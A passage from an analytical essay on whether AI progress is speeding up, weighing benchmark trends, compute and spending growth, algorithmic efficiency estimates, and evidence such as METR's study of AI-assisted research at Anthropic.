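In METR's newer tests, too, models failed to design evaluations that METR's staff found useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still expect rapid improvement to continue. The gap could also widen while AI improves at both kinds of task, if it improves more slowly at open-ended ones.

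Naam converted the index scores of particular models to time horizons at an 80% success rate and compared them with what OpenAI and Google reported from their own employees' use of the same models. The converted figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

A large gap between tests and real work need not affect the pace of improvement. If real work were always 33 times harder than the tests, the time horizon on real work would start lower but still double every four months. Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts, which would mean a slower trend for real work. But the evidence covers four months at one company, and employees may assign harder jobs as the models improve, which would keep the success rate down.

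In mathematics, where results can be verified, the speedup extends to open research problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. Counterexamples, which a computer might find by searching, made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. So AI did not get these results mainly by searching for counterexamples.

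A common doubt about benchmarks is that a model may do well because it saw similar questions in training, but no one could have trained it on the solution to an unsolved problem. Solving these problems is weaker evidence of broad gains, because few kinds of intellectual work are as easy to check as a proof. The evidence supports a large speedup in mathematics and programming, and a smaller or slower one in work that depends on judgment, where gains are not yet well measured.

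### A general method and a general model

Between 2012 and 2016, deep learning was a general method that spread through one field after another, but the systems built with it were specialized. Success with photographs suggested that the method might work on speech, but someone still had to build a speech system to find out. Since 2022 the models themselves have been general, so when a company improves one, users in every field get the new version on the same day.

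General models should make the overall pace of AI progress more uneven, with larger speedups and more widely shared slowdowns. For example, if a new method gives each of four fields a one-time gain of 8 points, and the fields adopt it in four successive years, their average rises by 2 points a year and AI seems to advance smoothly. If one model serves all four fields, the average rises by 8 points in a single year and then stays flat. The total gain after four years is the same in both cases.

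A general model's benchmark scores all depend on the same training run, so its gains are easy to overcount as evidence of fast progress. If a new model beats the old one on 38 benchmarks, a single discovery, such as a better way to do reinforcement learning, may account for most of the gains.

Extra benchmarks add little independent evidence when their results are strongly correlated. Under the formula for correlated cases, with an illustrative correlation of 0.7, 38 benchmarks count as 1.41 independent cases, and a thousand would count as 1.43. Four separate systems with a correlation of 0.25 count as 2.3. The four fields of 2012–2016 may therefore provide more independent evidence about how speedups unfold than all the benchmarks in a modern index.

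The index itself has the same weakness. Epoch AI notes that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double the weight the method gives its questions, without adding any new information.

Using many benchmarks still helps to measure how good a particular model is. Each test has its own faults, such as wrong answer keys or questions that leaked into training data. If these faults are unrelated, averaging over 38 tests makes the error about six times smaller. A forecaster can therefore be fairly sure that Fable 5.2 is much stronger than GPT-5 but still have only one speedup to learn from. Results from other companies add more evidence because separate teams trained those models, but the teams read the same papers, hire from one another and soon adopt the same methods.

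### Whether generality stops progress from settling

The generality of the gains since 2022 matters to the comparison only if it affects whatever made earlier progress settle. There are several possible causes in the older record, and generality affects each differently.

One is the compute needed for further improvement. In image recognition, each cut in the error rate took a fixed multiple of compute, so exponential growth in compute produced a steady trend. General-purpose models follow a similar rule. Epoch AI compared models of different sizes within three families from Meta, each trained by a single recipe. Converted to the scale of the index, its results imply that ten times as much compute adds about 9 points, with estimates of 7 to 11 for the individual families. At that rate, gaining 14 points a year from compute alone would require over thirty times as much compute every year.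 Better methods supplied much of the actual gain. The rule held even though the index covers dozens of different tasks, so breadth has not reduced the compute needed for improvement.

Another possible cause is that each field could replace its old methods only once. This limit, too, remains when one method improves many tasks at once. A company can start using large-scale reasoning training only once, and later progress depends on how much further it can expand and refine that training.

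The third cause, exhaustion of the task, does change. A network that labels photographs almost perfectly has little left to improve, and AlphaGo's developers moved on after it had beaten the best human players. A general-purpose model that masters school mathematics can still improve at research mathematics, drafting contracts and designing drugs, so progress need not end when one task runs out.

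The effect of removing the ceiling depends on which pattern lay behind the ImageNet and Switchboard records. If progress was steady, the same trend can last longer. If progress was compounding until it reached the ceiling, a general model could keep accelerating where the older systems had to stop.

Two pieces of evidence favour the steady trend. Single-label image recognition had plenty of room for improvement, and its error fell at nearly the same rate for ten years. The index also had room to improve between September 2024 and June 2026, and it rose in a straight line. Fable 5.2 is evidence against a steady trend, but so far it is only one model. On balance, generality is a reason to expect the present trend to last longer than the old ones did, but only a weak reason to expect it to keep steepening.

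The indirect effects of this breadth could be larger. A better image classifier was worth money mainly to companies that needed to sort images, whereas a better general-purpose model can earn revenue from almost every industry, and that revenue can pay for the next round of training. Such a model can also do AI research. Breadth alone doesn't guarantee either effect, because the first depends on how fast spending can keep growing and the second on how much of the research the models can take over.

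## Larger sums and how fast they grow

In 2012 the AlexNet team trained its network in five or six days on two gaming graphics cards, which sold for about $500 each. AlphaGo's developers used 50 graphics processors for about a month to train the version they described in January 2016. The largest known data centre in late 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

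An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. With its chips 40% busy, Colossus 2 could do all the arithmetic in AlexNet's training in under a thousandth of a second, and in AlphaGo Zero's in about four minutes. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, roughly 200 million times AlexNet's, would cost about $140 million if an H100 rented for $2 an hour. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI across all companies is approaching $1 trillion a year.

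### Growth rates in the two periods

How fast AI should improve depends mostly on how fast compute grows, rather than on the size of these sums. When error falls as a power of compute, a laboratory that raises its spending on compute from $1,000 to $10,000 cuts its error by the same proportion as one that goes from $100 million to $1 billion.

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is growth by a factor of about 11.5 a year. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) studied a larger set of systems and found a doubling time of about six months, or a factor of about 4 a year. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending, and by a factor of 5 a year for leading language models since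 2020.

| Training runs | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Largest runs, 2012–2017 (OpenAI) | 3.4 months | 11.5 times |
| Deep learning systems, about 2010–2022 (Sevilla and colleagues) | about 6 months | 4 times |
| AI models since 2010 | 5.6 months | 4.4 times |
| Leading language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5 times |

OpenAI's figure depends heavily on AlphaGo Zero, which used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet had five years earlier. If AlphaGo Zero had used a tenth as much, the yearly growth factor would have been below 8. Even so, proportional growth today is at best slightly faster than in the earlier period, and it may be much slower.

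Deep learning arrived together with a large rise in the growth rate of training compute. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that before about 2010, compute doubled only every 20 months or so, which is roughly 1.5-fold growth a year. A power law predicts faster progress when compute growth rises like this. There was no similar rise in 2024. Epoch AI fits a single growth rate to training compute since 2020, yet progress on its capabilities index nearly doubled in speed partway through that period.

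Models from Meta gained about 9 index points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, fivefold annual growth in compute would add roughly 6 points a year. This matches the trend for non-reasoning models but is less than half of the 14 points a year gained since September 2024. Better methods must also have helped the non-reasoning models, so the true effect of compute may be smaller. In either case, faster growth in training compute did not cause the 2024 speedup.

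### How much comes from better methods

Greater efficiency would account for most of the rest. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in compute, that makes a thirtyfold gain, or about 13 index points a year. But Epoch AI derived its estimate from the same kind of benchmark data, so the agreement is only weak confirmation.

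Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress (improvement in methods) had been the main source of recent growth in models' abilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and outside estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the training total includes reinforcement learning.

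Outside estimates put GPT-4, from March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If compute had grown fivefold a year from there, a leading model in mid-2026 would have used more than a hundred times as much as GPT-4. Most of the 2026 Claude models used surprisingly little, less than five times as much as GPT-4, and were far more capable than it.

"Most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI computing, guesses that Claude Fable 5 used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that Anthropic's next large run will use about five times as many. The figure for one run also leaves out the experiments that made it efficient and any larger models that produced its training data. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

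The distinction between the computing used in one training run and a company's total computing will probably become more important. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article, reports his view that a company could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one run. A data centre the size of Colossus 2 could finish such a run in about two days, leaving nearly all its computing time for experiments, synthetic data and customers.

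### The dispute over efficiency estimates

Other estimates of algorithmic progress range from under 2 times a year to 60. They disagree partly because they measure different things.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. It uses data from 2023 to 2025 to track how the least compute needed to reach each level of ability fell as new models came out. The median result is a 16-fold gain in efficiency a year, and an average weighted by the analyst's judgment is about 60-fold. The analyst expects a gain of about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

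This measures how quickly companies reduce the compute needed for an existing ability, which may differ from how quickly better methods advance the frontier. For example, a company can train a small model on the output of a large one and reach the same score with far less compute. Critics also object that the result relies on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods, so any later model looks efficient next to them. However, some ability levels that do not involve those models still show gains of 16 to 26 times a year.

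At the other extreme, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, argues that the core learning algorithm has improved less than tenfold in efficiency since 2018, or about 30% a year. This estimate excludes the transformer itself, better data, reinforcement learning, tuning for particular chips, and a 2022 correction to how developers balanced model size against the amount of data. Tuning for chips can bring large gains, but they are limited because no chip can run at more than 100% of its capacity.

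The post's example is GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019 that cost about $43,000 to train. By 2026 a programmer could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. The post's rough breakdown is a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 8 from better data and 2.5 from tuning. Excluding hardware, the gain is a factor of 100 over seven years, or 1.9 times a year.

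Patel and Han (2026) found almost the same rate by experiment. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, they trained small models with every combination of public methods and public text collections from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together these give a factor of 44 over six years, or about 1.9 a year.

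Small models may be a poor guide to large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that saves 10% at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Patel and Han's experiment used at most 10¹⁹ operations. They add that much research on model design was meant to make larger runs possible, because training at scale tends to become unstable or run out of memory. Their experiment could not measure that benefit, and it did not include reinforcement learning. Careful data selection, however, may help small models more than large ones.

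The next table shows the share of progress that comes from each source under each estimate, if training compute grows fivefold a year. The shares use a logarithmic scale, on which yearly factors add instead of multiplying.

| Estimate | Gain in efficiency per year | Share of progress from methods |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm only | 1.3 times | 14% |
| Small models, public methods and data | 1.9 times | 28% |
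| Epoch AI's older estimate, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 41% |
| Epoch AI's estimate of December 2025 | 6 times | 53% |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 63% |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 72% |

*My picture of the present in AI*, another forum post, guesses that methods supply 60% or 80% of progress, which would require a gain from methods of at least elevenfold a year. Kaplan's statement also fits the lower half of the table, where methods supply more than half of progress. If the compute in each Claude model grew more slowly than fivefold a year, methods supplied a larger share of Anthropic's progress than these figures suggest.

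Methods that improve twentyfold every year produce a steady trend, just as methods that improve twofold do, so a high estimate doesn't by itself mean that progress will accelerate. For a forecast, it matters more whether methods would keep improving at that rate if compute grew more slowly.

Methods whose benefits grow with scale make this less likely. The transformer's advantage over older networks increased as training runs grew, so this one 2017 invention kept adding to measured efficiency for years. If runs stopped growing, that gain would stop too, even if researchers were just as inventive. Davidson expects the effect to be small, because companies probably compare models only a few months apart. In his made-up example, removing the effect lowers the yearly gain from about 3.3 times to 2.5 times.

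### Spending on research

The total amount of compute does matter for research, at least for a while. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

speed of progress in methods ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling research compute alone makes progress 37% faster, while doubling labour alone, including work by both people and AI systems, makes it 46% faster. Doubling both makes progress twice as fast. A company with a permanently larger research budget would therefore progress faster, as long as good ideas stayed equally easy to find. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, ideas get harder to find, and the extra speed fades unless compute keeps growing.

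Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the recent speedup at Anthropic. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speedup to help from AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments, and that counting this extra compute reduces AI's share to less than half.

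If Tadepalli is right, money contributed to the speedup more through experiments than through larger final runs. That contribution would also end more easily, because a company can't keep increasing its research compute faster than its total compute forever.

### Whether the 2024 speedup is temporary

Reinforcement learning has the same limit. *METR Time Horizons* argues that companies increased the compute for it quickly only because they started with so little, and the early models give this some support. DeepSeek's R1, for instance, improved a great deal with little extra training compute. OpenAI said that o3, released in April 2025, used about ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as o1, released four months earlier.

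Suppose total training compute starts at 100 units and grows fivefold a year, while compute for reinforcement learning starts at 1 unit and grows tenfold every six months.

| Time | Total training compute | Reinforcement learning | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 6 months | 224 | 10 | 4% |
| 12 months | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| 18 months | 1,118 | 1,000 | 89% |

Soon after 18 months, reinforcement learning would need more compute than the company has for training. From then on, its compute could grow only as fast as the total, by a factor of 5 a year instead of 100. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a third of its earlier pace. The speedup in this example is a one-time jump that takes a year and a half, so a forecaster who extended it in a straight line would greatly overestimate later growth. A starting share of 0.1% would postpone the slowdown to about 28 months.

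The argument's arithmetic is correct, but the predicted slowdown is late. The index rose at a constant rate from September 2024 to June 2026, and the newest scores are above that trend. xAI said that Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, so at least one large company had little room left by then for easy growth in reinforcement learning compute.

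Late adoption by some companies could explain part of the delay. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training about a year after OpenAI, Anthropic's gains would have kept the industry record rising after OpenAI's slowed. But OpenAI's gains don't seem to have slowed. Its best index score rose by at least 15 points a year, from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 169 for GPT-6 Astra in autumn 2026, about two years after its first reasoning model.

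Another reply is that compute is only one way to get more from reinforcement learning. Companies can also write better tasks, grade the attempts more accurately and start from a stronger pretrained model, and pretraining improved unusually fast in 2026. These gains could replace those that came from giving reinforcement learning a growing share of the budget. They could also run out, and the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted for 2026 or 2027 could still come in 2027.

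The latest results could also reflect a one-time increase. Todd noted that Claude Mythos Preview cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. If its training compute also rose about fivefold, Anthropic made a typical year's increase in one step, and progress should slow afterwards.

The earlier period also began from a small base. Researchers who had trained on two graphics cards could move to dozens and then hundreds within a few years, so the largest training runs grew more than tenfold a year. Once the easiest growth was over, the rate slowed to about fivefold a year, but error in single-label image recognition kept falling nearly as fast as before. The comparison is loose, because the best image networks were no longer the largest training runs by then.

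### Limits on further growth

Training compute has been growing faster than the supply of chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, down from about 6 in 2023. Companies have made up the difference by running each training job for longer and using a larger share of the world's chips.

Training runs cannot keep getting longer for long, nor can the leading laboratories' share of the world's chips keep rising. Epoch AI finds that runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and expects them to reach nine months around 2027. Beyond that length, a company would usually do better to wait and start with newer chips and methods. If longer runs supply a factor of 1.4, the rising share of chips must supply roughly another 1.4 to bring 2.5 up to 5. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute is still outside the leading laboratories,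 so they have room to expand, but their share may become much larger within a few years.

Once both sources are exhausted, training compute could grow only as fast as the chip supply, about 2.5 times a year. Compute would then add about 3.6 index points a year instead of 6.3. If methods kept improving at the same rate, the whole index would rise by about 11 points a year instead of 14. If improvement in methods slowed in proportion to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues' model implies in the long run, the index would rise by about 8 points a year, the same pace as before the speedup.

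Faster growth in the chip supply would require extraordinary spending. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance each year, so increasing capacity 2.5 times a year takes about 1.7 times as much money each year. Starting from $1 trillion, yearly spending would reach nearly $5 trillion after three years, around 4% of the world's current economic output. Fivefold yearly growth in capacity would take about 3.4 times as much money each year and cost $38 trillion a year after three years, nearly a third of world output.

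Electricity and construction also slow growth. The largest data centres need close to a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and take about two years to build. Meta's Hyperion site should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028, about two and a half times the capacity of Colossus 2. At that rate, the capacity of the largest single site would grow a little over twofold a year. A company can train across several sites at once, so the capacity of one site doesn't strictly limit the size of a training run.

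In its overview, Epoch AI expects recent trends in compute and cost to continue through 2030. It is more cautious in its analysis of who owns the chips, where it warns that sustaining growth after the leading companies have absorbed most of the supply would require "dramatic economic changes". Both can be right if those companies keep increasing their share of the chips for several more years, but the ownership analysis suggests that a slowdown before 2030 is quite possible.

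### Revenue that pays for more compute

In the earlier period, little of the money for larger training runs came from the systems themselves. AlexNet earned nothing directly, although Google paid $44 million for its creators' company in 2013. AlphaGo was never a product, and Google funded DeepMind from its advertising profits. Better speech recognition and translation improved services that Google and Microsoft already offered. This gave the companies a reason to invest, but no separate income that grew with each new model.

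Today's leading companies sell access to their models. According to Epoch AI, rapid growth in revenue and funding has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute faster than the world's total compute has grown. A better model attracts more paying customers, whose money buys more compute for the next model.

This cycle produces lasting growth only if revenue grows at least as fast as compute. Suppose a company spends a fixed share of its revenue on compute, and its revenue rises as the square root of the compute it uses. A fivefold increase in compute multiplies revenue by 2.2, which pays for only 2.2 times as much compute in the next round. In the two rounds after that, compute grows by factors of 1.5 and 1.2, so growth soon fades. If revenue rose in direct proportion to compute, compute would keep growing fivefold each round, and if revenue rose faster than that, growth would accelerate.

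Cheaper chips and better methods improve these odds because the same money then buys a more capable model. Outside investors can also pay for compute years before the revenue arrives, so growth depends less on current sales and more on investors' confidence. If revenue disappointed them, spending could fall sharply. Progress would then suffer because labs would have to forgo larger training runs and some of the experiments that lead to better methods. Google's advertising business protected DeepMind from that risk.

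### Which way investment points

The larger sums are therefore no reason to expect a steeper trend. Compute is growing at a rate well within the range of the earlier period, when growth of this kind produced steady improvement in image recognition. On this point the earlier period is still a fair guide, and it suggests a steady trend for as long as compute keeps growing at its present rate.

How long that can last depends more on the size of the sums. AlexNet was trained on $1,000 worth of graphics cards, and spending on a single run could double thirty times from there before it reached $1 trillion. Spending by the whole industry is already near $1 trillion, and fewer than seven more doublings would bring it to the world's entire current output. That would take about four years if spending grew 3.4-fold a year, the rate needed to increase capacity fivefold a year, and about nine years if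 it grew 1.7-fold. In both cases, growth in spending would have to slow well before then.

Over the next year or two, investment supports the new rate of progress, helped by revenue and by chips that leading companies don't yet use. By the end of the decade, investment is more likely to slow progress than to speed it up. Compounding growth would need another cause, such as AI systems that find better methods faster than the supply of compute grows.

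## AI systems doing AI research

Between 2012 and 2016, research effort grew because companies hired more people and bought more computers. Researchers now also use AI models to write code, run experiments and analyse results as they build the next models, so each improvement can add to the effort behind the next one. A single increase in effort would only raise the pace of progress, but an increase with every improvement could make progress compound.

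### When feedback compounds

Let *A* be the efficiency of AI methods, so that doubling *A* halves the compute needed for a given ability. As *A* rises, AI systems contribute more research effort, but the remaining ideas get harder to find. A simple equation combines the two effects:

growth rate of *A* = *kX* × *A*^*α* ÷ *A*^*β* = *kX* × *A*^(*α* − *β*)

Here *X* is the effort that people and their computers supply without AI's help, and *k* is a constant. Each doubling of *A* multiplies total effort by 2^*α* and the work needed for the next doubling by 2^*β*. If *X* stays fixed, each doubling takes less time than the last when *α* is greater than *β*, because effort grows faster than the work needed, and more time when *α* is smaller.

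The table gives the months that each doubling takes when *X* is fixed, *β* is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months.

| Doubling | No help from AI (*α* = 0) | Weak feedback (*α* = 0.25) | Strong feedback (*α* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 8.5 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Third | 12.0 | 8.5 | 3.0 |
| Fourth | 17.0 | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| Fifth | 24.0 | 12.0 | 1.5 |
| All five | 67 | 44 | 17 |

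With strong feedback, infinitely many doublings would fit into 21 months, so the equation must stop holding before then. With weak feedback, progress still slows, although the fifth doubling takes half as long as it would without AI.

Real companies keep hiring and buying chips, so *X* grows too. Progress then becomes steady once the growth of *X* exactly offsets the part of the rising difficulty that AI's help doesn't cover:

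steady growth rate of *A* = growth rate of *X* ÷ (*β* − *α*)

If *X* doubles every year, methods improve by two doublings a year without AI and by four with weak feedback. So feedback too weak to compound can still double the pace of progress for as long as *X* keeps growing. A forecaster who sees progress double in speed after AI starts to help can't conclude from this alone that it will keep accelerating.

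### Limited compute for experiments

Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. Suppose an experiment takes five days of human work and five days of computing. If AI makes the human work ten times as fast, the experiment takes 5.5 days instead of 10, a speedup of 1.8 times. Even if the human work took no time at all, the pace would only double. Researchers can cut some of the computing time by choosing experiments more carefully or by testing ideas on smaller models.

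Tadepalli allows for this flexibility by using a formula from the AI forecaster Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. The formula sets no ceiling, but feedback is weaker if compute stays fixed. In the strong-feedback example, *α* then falls from 1 to 0.55, barely above *β*, and the first three doublings take 6.0, 5.8 and 5.6 months.

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he also calls labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 "somewhat plausible". In the same example, progress would slow down at 0.3 and clearly compound at 0.7.

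### Automated network design in 2016

Neural architecture search was the closest that the 2012–2016 period came to AI systems doing AI research. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, two researchers at Google, trained one neural network to write descriptions of others. Their program built each described network, trained it to label small photographs and measured its accuracy. The first network received that accuracy as its reward, so reinforcement learning made it more likely to produce designs similar to those that had scored well.

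The search tried 12,800 designs, using 800 graphics processors at a time. The best design had an error rate of 3.65%, about a tenth of a percentage point better than the best comparable human design. A later version of the search produced the Google network that reached 17.3% error on single-label ImageNet in 2017, roughly one point better than the best published human design.

These gains fed back very little into AI research, so *α* in the equation was close to zero. The winning networks could only label photographs, and couldn't help the next search by proposing designs or writing training code. People also chose the building blocks, the task and the reward.

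### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed outside study of whether the loop now works. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

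The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare the pace of progress since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Recent pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main result | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
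| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress in one. Including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview and no change in the trend, but the recent internal models don't fit that description.

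Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The estimate could also be too high if the earlier period was unusually slow.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and other causes alone would have raised the pace to about 1.2 times the old one. METR thinks non-AI causes probably mattered in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human direction, although researchers saw "signs of life".

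Tadepalli's objection about research compute changes the split. Under Greenblatt's exponents, 55% of the gain would come from labour and 45% from compute, so METR's 80% would split into 44% from AI's own work and 36% from the extra compute.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to avoid helping other developers. The redactions include intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader with full access might reach a different number.

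Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions.

Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

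Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, provided AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

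### Code, releases and research

In September 2026 Anthropic proposed three public measures: how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. On the first measure, the company says Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026). According to Mowshowitz, Todd extrapolated the company's data and estimated that Claude would lead internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

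The share of research work that AI systems do is difficult to convert into a speedup. An AI system could lead a quarter of all projects and save little time if they were the easy ones, or lead none and save a great deal of time by writing everyone's code.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

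Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, estimated how much research output would rise if researchers produced eight times as much code. He assumed that they used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. In a standard economic model, their output then rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The productivity gain hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers move their time to other tasks, so eight times as much code means AI made coding at least 23 times as fast. The time this frees for thinking and planning makes them about 2.75 times as productive. If code is an excellent substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, so the same increase in code means coding is only about four times as fast, and they are 3.1 times as productive.

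The quality of the code matters more. If AI mostly speeds up unimportant code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write longer programs to do the same job. Data from ten developers suggest AI-assisted code is about 1.8 times as long (range 1.2 to 2.6), and correcting for this lowers the estimate to about 2. Kwa's central guess is 2.5, but others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

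Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not keep pace. If research responded to extra code as weakly as releases did, eight times as much code would make a researcher about 1.7 times as productive. The comparison is loose, since a release also needs testing, approval and customers, while researchers only need their code to answer a question.

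### Why self-reported gains are unreliable

In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive on average. Greenblatt doubted that this meant working four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. His low-confidence guess was 1.55 times, and he believed well-informed employees would say something similar. He said a true fourfold gain would have cut his median estimate of the time until a fully automated coder from four years to about 1.3.

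Part of the problem is that people may be answering different questions. Someone might correctly say that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, even though they would never have done half of it by hand. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked people separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

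The questionnaires can also be poor. METR (2026) criticised one that Anthropic had used in February to argue that the risks from automated research were low. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

People also misjudge their own speed. In a METR trial published in 2025, experienced open-source developers were randomly assigned to do each task with or without AI tools. They believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Those tools are now several generations old, and some of the developers had little practice with them.

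METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools but judged the results unreliable (METR, 2026). More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which removed many of the people AI helped most. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not accurately time people who ran several AI agents at once. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the measured speedup at 1.04 to 1.2 times and notes that METR considered this too low. METR believes AI was helping developers more by early 2026 than in the original trial.

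The trial is therefore a poor guide to how much AI helps today, but it is still a good reason to distrust surveys. Sceptical forecasts can also be too low. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI progress in 2026 to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast. METR's estimate was well above that.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

AI has to make researchers much more than twice as fast to double the pace of AI progress. Greenblatt assumes that two-thirds of progress comes from better methods and the rest from larger training runs, and that AI's help speeds up only the methods. Methods must then improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total. If compute for experiments stays fixed, his formula implies that researchers must work 5.3 times as fast to achieve this.

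Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a higher figure. She estimates that methods must improve two to three times as fast. She treats labour and experiments as equally important, so she squares this speedup to get a factor of four to nine for labour. She then raises the factor to about ten because the easy ideas are gone after several months of faster progress.

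| Estimate | Speedup of researchers | What would double |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa | 3.5 times | Research progress only |
| Greenblatt | 5.3 times | All AI progress |
| AI Futures Project's model, as Greenblatt understands it | 8 times | All AI progress |
| Cotra | About 10 times | All AI progress, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic in April 2026, as Greenblatt reads it | About 40 times | All AI progress |

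Cotra notes that a factor of ten is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff now informally report. This similarity is weak support, given the record of such reports.

The code figures fit the lower of METR's estimates better. If progress is 1.4 times as fast and AI supplies 80% of the increase, then by Greenblatt's formula researchers must be about twice as fast, slightly less than Kwa's central guess of 2.5. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, they must be 3.8 times as fast. That is possible if AI also helps with work other than coding, or if its help grew a lot between spring and October. If neither is true, METR credited AI with progress that came from something else.

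### The timing objection

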